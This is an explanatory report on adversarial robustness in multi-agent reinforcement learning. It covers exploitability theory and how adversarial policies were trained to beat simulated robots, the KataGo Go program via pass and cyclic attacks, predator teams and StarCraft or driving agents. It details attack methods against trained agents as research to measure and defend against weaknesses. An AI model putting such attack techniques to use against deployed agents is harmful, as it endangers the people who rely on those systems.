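# Adversarial robustness of learned policies in multi-agent settings, and what it implies for safety against worst-case opponents

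## What is a worst-case opponent, and what would it mean to be safe against one?

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, chooses its next action from what it observes. In most current systems, the rule is a neural network produced by training. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which such a policy keeps working when somebody picks its opponents, or tampers with its inputs, to make it fail. The problem arises wherever a trained agent shares its surroundings with people or machines that could gain from its mistakes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) mention autonomous driving, negotiation and automated trading in *Adversarial Policies*. A policy may beat almost everyone it meets and still lose to one opponent built to beat it, and researchers in this field want to know how much it can lose.

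Agents usually learn through reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward over time. An agent learning a game also needs an opponent, and in self-play it plays against copies or past versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. These results describe how a policy performs against opponents it has already met. Reasoning about other opponents requires a model that includes every possible one.

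### The game and its value

That model is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced it, and four decades later Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed it as the footing for learning with several agents. The two-player zero-sum version consists of six things:

$$G = (S, A_1, A_2, P, r, \gamma)$$

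Here $S$ is the set of states, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the actions open to each player. $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the players choose actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a,b)$ is player 1's reward for that round. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; Littman suggests thinking of it as the chance that the game goes on after the current move. In each round both players see the state and choose at the same time. Player 1 receives $r$, player 2 receives $-r$, and the game moves to its next state. Player 1's payoff, when the players follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ from a given starting state, is the expected discounted total:

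$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right]$$

Zhang and colleagues study the more general case where each player sees only part of the state, as in poker. The definitions below also apply to that case if we replace the state with what a player has observed so far.

Assuming a zero-sum game restricts a worst-case analysis less than it might seem to, even in settings like driving, where most people would rather not crash. Whatever an opponent wants, it follows some policy, and a bound that holds against every policy covers that one too. Such a bound is pessimistic, though. Gleave and colleagues point out that in collaborative settings such as driving, even the optimal policy may be exploitable, so they study only zero-sum games.

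An agent alone in its environment always has a policy that no other policy improves on. In a game there is often no such thing, because the ranking of policies changes with the opponent. Game theorists get round this, Littman explains, by judging each policy against the opponent that makes it look worst. The best score under that rule is the value of the game:

$$V^* = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

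The left-hand expression is the most that player 1 can secure if player 2 knows $\pi_1$ and picks the most damaging reply. The right-hand expression reverses the order, so player 1 replies to player 2's policy. The two values often differ when policies are deterministic, but they are equal when the players may randomise.

Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, proves this for games with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the value of every possible next state were known. The current round would then be an ordinary one-shot game, in which each pair of actions has a single number attached: the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. One-shot games of this kind always have a value, written "val" here, so the values of the states must satisfy

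$$V(s) = \operatorname{val}_{a,b}\left[\, r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s') \right]$$

The right-hand side turns any guess at $V$ into a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the new ones differ by at most $\gamma d$, so repeating the step converges to a single solution. A player who uses the optimal mixture for the one-shot game in each state guarantees at least $V(s)$ and needs to know only the current state.

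### Best responses and exploitability

A best response to a policy is the opponent policy that does as well as possible against it. Exploitability is the amount by which a policy's payoff against its best response falls short of the value of the game. In the notation of this section, the definitions that Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use are

$$b(\pi_1) = \arg\min_{\pi_2} J(\pi_1,\pi_2), \qquad \operatorname{expl}(\pi_1) = V^* - J(\pi_1, b(\pi_1))$$

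For example, in rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, Littman finds the value of the game by looking for the largest number $v$ such that some mixture of moves earns at least $v$ on average against each of the opponent's three moves. The value is $v = 0$, which a player guarantees by playing each move one third of the time at random.

Now take a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, rock loses, paper draws and scissors wins, so the average per round is

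$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0) + \tfrac{1}{4}(+1) = -0.25$$

The same sum gives 0 against an opponent who always plays rock and +0.25 against one who always plays scissors. Mixing moves gives a weighted average of these results, so it cannot push the player below −0.25. Always playing paper is therefore a best response, and the exploitability is $0 - (-0.25) = 0.25$.

A rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock breaks even against opponents who choose at random and comes out ahead in a crowd that favours scissors. Thousands of such games would not reveal the player's weakness. The exploiter, who always plays paper, is a terrible player too, since anyone who always plays scissors beats it every time. A best response only has to do well against one particular opponent, so it need not be strong in general.

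The value of a larger game is usually unknown, but Timbers and colleagues compute exploitability without it by adding up a policy's exploitability in each of the two seats. The value enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and leaves the total that the two best responses win.

### Why the attacker has the easier problem

The victim, meaning the policy under attack, normally stays fixed while the attacker prepares. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic: in safety-critical work, engineers validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. With the victim frozen as player 1, its choices become part of the environment. From the attacker's side, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $b$ is

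$$P_{\text{att}}(s' \mid s,b) = \sum_{a} \pi_1(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

and the attacker's reward averages over the victim's actions in the same way. No second player is left. This is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm applies to it. (If the victim remembers earlier rounds, its memory has to count as part of the state.) The attacker needs no formula for $P$ or $\pi_1$ either, since it can learn by playing. Nor does it need to randomise. Littman notes that single-agent problems of this kind always have a deterministic optimal policy, and "always paper" is one.

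Littman's experiment shows how large the effect can be. Littman trained four policies, each for a million steps, to play a simplified form of soccer on a four-by-five grid. Two were trained with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, and two with minimax-Q, a variant that evaluates each state assuming a worst-case opponent. All four won more than 99 percent of their games against an opponent moving at random. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger against it. The Q-learning policies won none of their games, about 5,500 for one and 1,200 for the other. Both were deterministic, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0 and 37.5 percent. In theory, an optimal policy would have broken even, so a million steps had not been enough to reach one.

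In a toy game, one can compute the best response exactly. This requires walking through the entire game tree, which Timbers and colleagues call barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit poker has around $10^{160}$ and Go around $10^{170}$. In games this large, attackers train an approximate best response, which may be weaker than the exact one. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular victim fail, using only actions that the shared environment allows.

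### What the attacker may do

A worst-case opponent is the worst attacker in some set. The threat model defines that set by specifying what an attacker can control, what it can observe and what resources it can use. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on multi-agent learning, sorts the literature by the attacker's point of entry. Four kinds of attacker matter most here.

| Attacker | Controls | Usual limit | Example |
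|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent in the shared world | Its own actions | The rules of the game, or physics | A driver who swerves to mislead a self-driving car |
| Alters observations | What the victim's sensors report | A cap on the size of the change | GPS spoofing |
| Alters messages | What teammates tell each other | Often only which messages it can reach | Interception on a network |
| Corrupted teammate | The actions of one or more team members | The number of members | A hijacked robot in a team |

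An opponent that acts within the shared world needs the least access. Standen and colleagues call this attack the most feasible of those they cover, but also the most difficult and least effective. The claim that it is the least effective is hard to reconcile with *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), whose adversaries only placed stones or passed.

Attackers in the same row of the table can differ greatly. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers one attacker who reads the agents' observations before changing them, and a weaker one who changes them without reading them, as in GPS or lidar spoofing. Neither attacker can see the agents' actions, rewards or policies. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the full state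 of the environment and the victims' algorithms, but who can make only bounded changes to the observations of a chosen subset of agents. Both papers study "observation attacks", but a result from one doesn't transfer to the other without further argument.

Messages are a special case because trained agents often communicate in codes that no human can read. Standen and colleagues point out that the usual limits on how much an attacker can change a message may serve no purpose here, since nobody would notice a large change. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo study an attacker who uses the trained networks' gradients to find the most vulnerable message, agent and moment. A corrupted teammate gives the attacker more control, because the attacker runs that agent directly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) lists this kind of direct control among the basic threats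 to systems of interacting AI agents.

The limit on an attacker's effort is easy to overlook. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to only one line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the worst possible exploitability, but the first is harder to beat because the winning line takes effort to find. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about Go, where perfect play is out of reach and every program must therefore have weaknesses. They report how much computation the adversary used alongside its win rate, because otherwise one could train a Go program for longer until it was stronger and call it an attack.

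### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Average-case performance is a policy's average payoff against some population of opponents, such as its training partners. Worst-case robustness is the payoff it earns against the most damaging attacker the threat model allows. A robustness certificate is a proof that the policy's action or total reward stays within stated bounds for every disturbance in a stated set. A safety guarantee is a proof that the whole system never enters a state defined as failure, under stated assumptions about its dynamics and opponents.

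The set named in a certificate deserves a close look. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, let an attacker add an error $\delta_t$ to the observed state at each step, subject to a budget $\epsilon$ for the whole episode:

$$\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \delta_t \rVert_p^p\right)^{1/p} \le \epsilon$$

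The attacker may spend the budget all at once or spread it out, and can change the agent's observations but not the true state. For every such sequence of observation errors, the method gives a lower bound on a risk-adjusted measure of total reward.

In a safety guarantee, failure is defined as a set of states, with no direct link to reward. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four-legged robots race to reach each other's touchdown line. A robot fails if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Proving safety here means finding states from which the robot can avoid failure whatever its opponent does.

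A policy with zero exploitability secures the value of the game, but that value may be bad, so zero exploitability doesn't prove that the policy is safe. A robot that plays perfectly has zero exploitability, but it will still collide if it starts where its opponent can force a collision. Conversely, a robot that stands still in a far corner, out of reach, may be perfectly safe and lose every match.

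### Bounding the worst case from two sides

Outside small games nobody can compute the worst case, but it is possible to trap it. Let $\Pi$ be the set of opponents that the threat model allows, $\hat\pi_2$ an opponent from that set that somebody has found, and $L$ a certified floor on the victim's payoff. Then

$$L \;\le\; \min_{\pi_2 \in \Pi} J(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;\le\; J(\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)$$

A policy's worst-case loss is at least the loss that a successful attack causes and at most the bound that a certificate proves, but its exact value between those limits is unknown.

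The rock-heavy player is a convenient test because its worst case is known to be an average loss of 0.25 per round. Suppose an attacker plays paper 60 percent of the time and rock the rest. The attacker wins an average of 0.15 per round, so the player's worst case is a loss of at least 0.15. Now suppose an analyst notices that the player never uses any move more than half the time. Each opposing move beats exactly one of the player's moves, so no opponent can win more than half the rounds, and the average loss can't exceed 0.5. Both bounds are correct, but neither is close to 0.25. A stronger attack or a sharper proof would narrow the gap between them.

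Real attacks also fall short of the worst case. Timbers and colleagues tested their learned exploiter on a poker policy that always calls, for which the maximum possible winnings are known. A perfect exploiter wins 2.33 big blinds (the standard unit bet) per game, added over both seats. The learned one won 1.61, or 69 percent of that, even though the policy is about as simple as one could design. Researchers tighten the estimate by trying more attackers and keeping the best result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three best responses by different methods and still describes the result as a lower bound on exploitability. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tried 432 settings of a single attack method on six defended policies and found that the settings that worked best against one policy often failed against another.

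The gap between the two bounds can be large. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures both for a simulated running robot whose attacker corrupts 10 or 20 percent of the training data. Under two attacks, the robot earned far more reward than the certified minimum. The paper attributes the gap to the certificate being conservative, as worst-case bounds tend to be. That may well be right, but two attacks cannot establish it, because a better attack might have brought the reward much closer to the minimum.

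The two ends also have to refer to the same threat model and payoff, and in this literature they often don't. Li and colleagues' certificate covers limited errors in what the agent observes while the world stays unchanged. An adversarial policy changes the world, and the victim observes the change accurately, so such a certificate gives no lower bound on a robot's results against an opponent that deliberately lies down on the pitch, which is roughly what some of Gleave and colleagues' adversaries learned to do.

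## How is an opponent found that beats a given policy, and how much does the policy lose?

Gleave and colleagues first described how to train the robots that win by lying down in a 2019 paper, which appeared at a conference in 2020. They attacked policies that another research group had released in 2018, and did so only by playing against them.

The attacker trains a new policy from scratch against the victim, whose own policy stays fixed. The new policy receives a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Gleave and colleagues trained the attacking policy with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected, and keeps each change to the policy small. The attacker can play as many games as it likes and observe what the victim does, but it can't look inside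 the victim's network.

The adversary trains only on wins and losses, whereas the victims also received more frequent rewards early in training. The adversary therefore has no incentive to run, block or even stand unless doing so helps it beat this particular victim.

### Robots that win without standing up

The victims were humanoid and four-legged robots in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out, and in Sumo each robot tries to stay on its feet until the other falls. Every robot receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained through self-play for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 percent as many, in about eight hours on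 four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary played the blocker and won 86 percent of its games, compared with 47 percent for the normal blocker that had trained alongside the runner. The adversary never stood up. It collapsed into a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend didn't stand up either.

In Sumo, a robot that falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The Sumo results also depend on a rule change. Originally, the game was a draw if a robot fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such falls as losses so that an adversary could win without contact.

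In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) reran the attack to compare it with their own and got lower win rates. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 56 percent of games, against 38 percent for the normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each victim, which may account for some of the difference. But the normal blocker also did worse in the rerun, so the set-ups probably differed in other ways. In both studies, the adversary beat the runner more often than the normal blocker did.

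The rerun also shows that an attack can fall far short of the worst case. In Kick and Defend, the older attack won 48 percent of games against a victim that Bui and colleagues' method beat in 89 percent.

### Why lying down works

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary, lying in a heap on the floor, won simply by being an obstacle. They blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the opponent's joint positions in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting pose. As expected, this helped the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 percent. Against the adversary, however, the blinded runner won 99 percent of its games. The runner's network and the adversary were unchanged, and the adversary's body was still on the track, so seeing the adversary's pose must have been what made the runner fall. The other games showed the same tendency less clearly.

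Bui and colleagues ran the opposite test and blinded the adversaries to the victim. A normal blocker's win rate fell from 38 to 1 percent when it couldn't see the runner, but the win rate of an adversary trained with Gleave and colleagues' older method fell only from 56 to 48 percent. That adversary hardly needs to know where the runner is, because it wins mostly by holding the right posture.

In most of these games, the adversary has to find one of the particular strange poses that the victim handles badly, because unfamiliar behavior alone rarely wins. Gleave and colleagues tested an opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force, neither of which the victims had met before. Both won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. They won 30 to 50 percent in Kick and Defend, so that victim was easier to disrupt.

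The same comparison shows that unusual activity in the victim's network accompanies the attack but doesn't explain it. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations from the network at each of 20,000 timesteps against a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model, a mixture of 20 bell-shaped clusters, to them. They then calculated how probable the victim's activations against other opponents were under this model. The adversary produced the least probable activations, but the random opponent's were only slightly more probable, and the random opponent hardly ever won. In Sumo with humanoids, even some normal opponents produced activations as improbable as the random opponent's.

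Gleave and colleagues also suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the victim's input. They compared Sumo between humanoids, where the opponent's joints supply 24 of the numbers the victim receives, with Sumo between four-legged robots, where they supply 15. The adversary did much worse with four legs. In Bui and colleagues' rerun, it won 10 percent of those games, compared with 39 percent for a normal opponent. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a four-legged robot is also more stable and, as Bui and colleagues note, can easily get a draw by jumping to the ground. A better test would keep the body the same and hide the opponent's joints from the victim a few at a time.

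### Building an attack on a superhuman Go program

A small error in one joint can topple a simulated humanoid. In 2022, Wang and colleagues chose KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, as a target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

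KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play directly from the move probabilities, but it normally searches ahead first. The positions it examines before a move are called search visits, and more visits make it stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search is about as good as a top-100 European player, and that beyond 128 visits it is stronger than any human.

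In self-play, a program learns from both sides of every game. Wang and colleagues instead had their adversary play against a frozen KataGo and learn only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary also searches ahead, and its search is where the attack differs most from ordinary Go programs. A normal search repeatedly walks down a tree of possible continuations. On its own turn at position $x$, the program steps to the next position $c$ with the highest score

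$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions the search has examined from $c$ onwards, $\hat\pi(c \mid x)$ is the probability that its network gives to the move, and $S$ is the number of positions examined so far below a given point. The first term favours moves with high estimated value, the second favours moves to which the network gives high probability but which the search has barely explored, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. On the opponent's turns, a normal search subtracts the second term and picks the move with the lowest score, which in effect models the opponent as evaluating positions in the same way but aiming for the opposite result.

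Wang and colleagues kept the rule for the adversary's turns and dropped it for the victim's. There, the search draws a move at random from the probabilities that KataGo's own network gives:

$$c \sim \pi_{\text{victim}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

The adversarial search looks for moves that KataGo answers badly, even if they would fail against the best reply. Suppose a trap wins the game unless the opponent finds one obvious reply. A normal search soon finds that reply and rejects the trap. But if KataGo's network gives the reply a probability of only 2 percent, the adversarial search gives the trap a 98 percent chance of winning.

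To do this, the attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position but doesn't need to see its weights. This is more access than the robot attack needed. The random draw represents KataGo playing without search, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when it does search. Wang and colleagues built a more accurate version that runs a full KataGo search at each of the victim's simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, and they used it sparingly.

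An untrained adversary would lose every game against the finished KataGo and learn slowly, if at all. Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs against a series of networks that KataGo's developers had published from throughout its training. The adversary started against an early network and moved to a stronger one once it was winning more than half its games. It could learn something even from defeats, because its network was also trained on side tasks such as predicting which player would end up owning each point on the board.

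### The pass attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The first adversary secured a small corner and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. Under the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules used in these games, KataGo got nothing for an area that still contained enemy stones, even though it could have captured them by playing on.

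This adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20.4 days of computing on a V100, a graphics processor common in machine learning. Training KataGo had taken at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary needed at most 0.13 percent as much computing. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent and its winning margin at about 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

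Some Go players objected that this is a dispute about scoring. Two humans would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them from the board, and KataGo has optional settings that make it play according to such conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those settings off. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input and had trained under several sets, of which the rules used in these games were the most common. The defeats were therefore real, but the flaw behind them was shallow, since KataGo was safe from the attack when it searched with as few as 32 visits. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a script that chose legal moves at random.

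Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo with a hand-written rule that prevents it from passing until passing can no longer affect the result. The patched program was about as strong as the original and beat the pass adversary in all 1,000 test games. They then froze the patched program and trained a new adversary against it.

### The cyclic attack

The second adversary trained in 28 stages. It first played a small, early KataGo network with the patch and no search, then stronger networks up to the strongest. The remaining stages kept that network and gradually raised its search budget to 131,072 visits. The adversary found a weakness unrelated to passing.

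In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small group of stones in one corner that looked doomed. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74 the adversary enclosed the ring from outside, which took more than a hundred moves. Up to move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the whole ring. In games like this one, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

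| Attack | KataGo version | Search visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Original | No search | 99.9% |
| Pass | Original | 8 | 15% (88% with the costlier search) |
| Pass | Patched | No search | 0% |
| Cyclic | Patched | No search | 100% |
| Cyclic | Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Cyclic | Original | 1 million | 82% |
| Cyclic | Original | 10 million | 72% |

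The cyclic adversary won 97.3 percent of its games against the original KataGo, slightly more than against the patched version, so it can't be exploiting the patch. This check matters because the patch had created a weakness of its own. The patched program couldn't pass, so it sometimes had to make a move that lost it a group. In another run, an adversary learned to exploit this weakness, and that adversary lost to the unpatched program.

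The last two rows rest on only 50 games each, and the adversary's true win rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from about 58 to 83 percent. Even losing about 58 percent of games would be a very poor result for a program that plays far beyond any human and, at this setting, takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Timbers and colleagues, working at about the same time with a similar method, beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90 percent of games without search and 65 percent at 800 visits, so KataGo isn't the only Go program with this kind of problem.

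When KataGo loses to the adversary, it loses by a wide margin. *Adversarial policies in Go* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), the website that accompanies the paper, has eight sample games against the 10-million-visit KataGo. The adversary wins six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and loses the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives away most of the board to set up its trap, so it has very little left if the trap fails.

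Training the cyclic attack took about 2,223 V100-days, far more than the pass attack and equal to 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. Much of that went to running KataGo's search during the later stages of training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's compute, won 94 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

More search helps the victim. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake at 1,600 visits and had it search them again. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But after the adversary trained against opponents with more search, the decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, up from 6.4, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the capture. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits, it still chose a losing move at a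 billion visits.

These numbers probably understate the problem. In 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, the adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then lost it. It made these mistakes because its simplified model of KataGo leaves out search. With the search that takes more compute, it found the right move in all five positions. A better adversary might therefore have won over 90 percent of the games, rather than the 82 percent in the table.

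All of this describes KataGo as it was in 2022. In December of that year, its developers began adding cyclic positions to its training. A later section discusses how well that worked.

### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the cyclic adversary also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing.

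People transferred the attack much better. One of Wang's colleagues, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy without computer help. The player builds a small group for the program to surround, encloses the resulting ring, and secures the capture before the program reacts, while holding enough of the rest of the board to win afterwards. On a public Go server, the expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program run by someone else, the strongest one available there at the time. The expert even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

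The human results suggest that keeping a system's network secret may not protect it. The algorithm had to run KataGo's network millions of times to find the weakness, but the expert could exploit it knowing only the idea behind the attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an attack on an open program and then use it against a closed one.

### Attackers who see less

An attacker without access to the victim's network can train a copy of it, as Bui and colleagues did in the robot games. While the adversary trains, a second network learns to imitate the victim from the games played so far, and a third learns to distinguish the imitation from the original, which forces the imitation to improve. At each step, the adversary receives the state of the game and the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action. The imitator took tens of millions of timesteps to train,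 and Wang and colleagues expect Go to need many more.

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could see the whole game. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers with only a partial view, using two-dimensional chases in which the victim is a team of two or three predators and the attacker controls one to four faster prey. In some tests, each predator was invisible to the prey with a certain probability. In others, the prey could see only a limited distance, or a forest hid any player inside it.

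What a prey animal should do depends a great deal on how many predators it can see, and a single policy has trouble covering every case. Ma and colleagues therefore train a separate policy for each possible number of visible predators and switch between them during play. The difficulty is that some cases hardly ever come up. If there are $N$ predators and each is visible with probability $\mu$, the prey sees exactly $k$ of them in a fraction

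$$\binom{N}{k}\mu^k(1-\mu)^{N-k}$$

of all steps. With three predators and $\mu = 0.75$, it sees all three 42 percent of the time and none of them less than 2 percent of the time. The policy for the empty field would get almost no practice. To make up for this, Ma and colleagues copy experience from one case to another, most often between neighbouring cases and into those with the least data.

The victims' performance fell to 52 percent of its normal level when predators were invisible at random, 56 percent with limited sight and 59 percent with the forest. The performance measure combined how often the predators caught the prey and how often they collided with it. The attack worked even when the prey never saw a predator.

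Those percentages are less alarming than they look, because the "normal level" comes from games against prey that move in a straight line at constant speed until they hit something. Almost any trained prey would do better than that. The trained prey mostly raced to the edge of the map and dodged from there, which is a sensible plan for the faster side, unlike a goalkeeper lying on the ground. A fairer comparison is with prey trained by self-play. With random invisibility, Ma and colleagues' method beat both self-play and a standard adversarial attack in 47 of 50 settings on catches and 49 of 50 on collisions. So only part of the 40 to 50 percent drop comes from training against these particular predators.

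In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents to attack a victim policy. These agents belong to neither side, take no part in the victim's task, and can influence the victim only through their shared environment. Peng and colleagues tested them in battles from the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator, where the neutral agents are other cars.

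A bystander can't just take the opposite of the victim's reward, because it doesn't know what that reward is. Peng and colleagues instead reward it for things that tend to make the victim fail, such as damage and delay. Judging these at every step would require a view of the whole battlefield, which the bystander doesn't have either. It learns only at the end whether the victim succeeded. So they train a network with memory, $M$, to spread that final result over the whole episode. It estimates a reward from each partial observation $o_t$, and training reduces the error

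$$\left(R_{\text{final}} - \sum_{t} M(o_t)\right)^2$$

where $R_{\text{final}}$ is the reward for the outcome. The bystanders then learn from the step-by-step estimates.

In the four StarCraft battles, the victims' win rates fell from between 95 and 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent. On a simulated motorway, success fell from 100 to 12 percent, and at a junction from 72 to 28 percent. (Peng and colleagues write that every scenario fell from at least 95 percent to at most 10, but their own results for driving don't bear this out.)

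Peng and colleagues also trained bystanders with an older kind of reward, keeping everything else the same. In the battle between two teams of eight marines, these bystanders reduced the victims' win rate by about 20 percent, compared with 80 percent for the new method, so the mere presence of extra units on the battlefield can't explain most of the new method's effect. In a harder battle, both kinds of bystander reduced the win rate by 90 percent, so that result doesn't show how much of the drop came from their presence alone.

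### Is the adversary just a better player?

Every Go program has weaknesses, so a sceptic could say that these attacks merely produced a stronger player, using a more efficient method and 14 percent of KataGo's computing budget. If so, we would learn little from the result about hidden flaws.

The adversaries' results against people rule this out. One of Wang and colleagues, a novice at Go, beat both of them, the pass adversary overwhelmingly and the cyclic one by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public server, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a beginner's grade. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves while it played humans, and this may have cost it some games. Wang and colleagues doubt that it made much difference, because the adversaries often do badly even against other versions of KataGo.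 So a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best players in the world. If strength were a single scale, that would be impossible. (The next section deals with such cycles.)

Other details also indicate that the adversary wins by making rings, which KataGo misjudges, rather than by calculating better. Its network is tiny, and evaluating a position with it takes about one forty-eighth of the computation that KataGo's needs. More search should help a player that wins by calculating better, but the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits and gained nothing from more. It won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points, which were also the only boards on which it built rings. The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who took positions containing a ring and changed the colour of one or two stones so that the ring was no longer closed. The best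 move and the fate of every group stayed the same, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards completely differently.

For the robots, the blinded runner is equally good evidence of a flaw in the victim's policy, since an opponent that won by being stronger would not become harmless when its victim stopped looking at it. The evidence from predators and bystanders is much thinner. Ma and colleagues' prey may just be good at running away. In the bystander case, three cars working together to obstruct a motorway might well defeat even a perfect driver. If so, the fall from 100 to 12 percent shows how much harm an attacker can do, but not that the victim's policy has a flaw.

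## Why does training by self-play leave weaknesses?

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. When strategies form a loop like this, a policy can keep improving against its latest opponent without becoming harder to exploit. Two-player zero-sum games have policies that no opponent can exploit, but self-play seldom reaches them.

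### What an equilibrium policy guarantees

The guarantee goes back to the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Under this theorem, if the players may randomise, a two-player zero-sum game has the same value whichever player reveals a policy first. The theorem applies to any finite table of payoffs, with a row for each of player 1's options and a column for each of player 2's. Poker and Go fit this form if each row or column stands for a complete plan, with a move for every situation that could come up. Two policies that each secure the value for their own side form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing policy alone. Player 1's equilibrium policy earns at least the value on average whatever player 2 does, even if player 2 knows the policy. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025)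 points out that if the players also swap seats, no opponent can do better than break even on average against equilibrium play.

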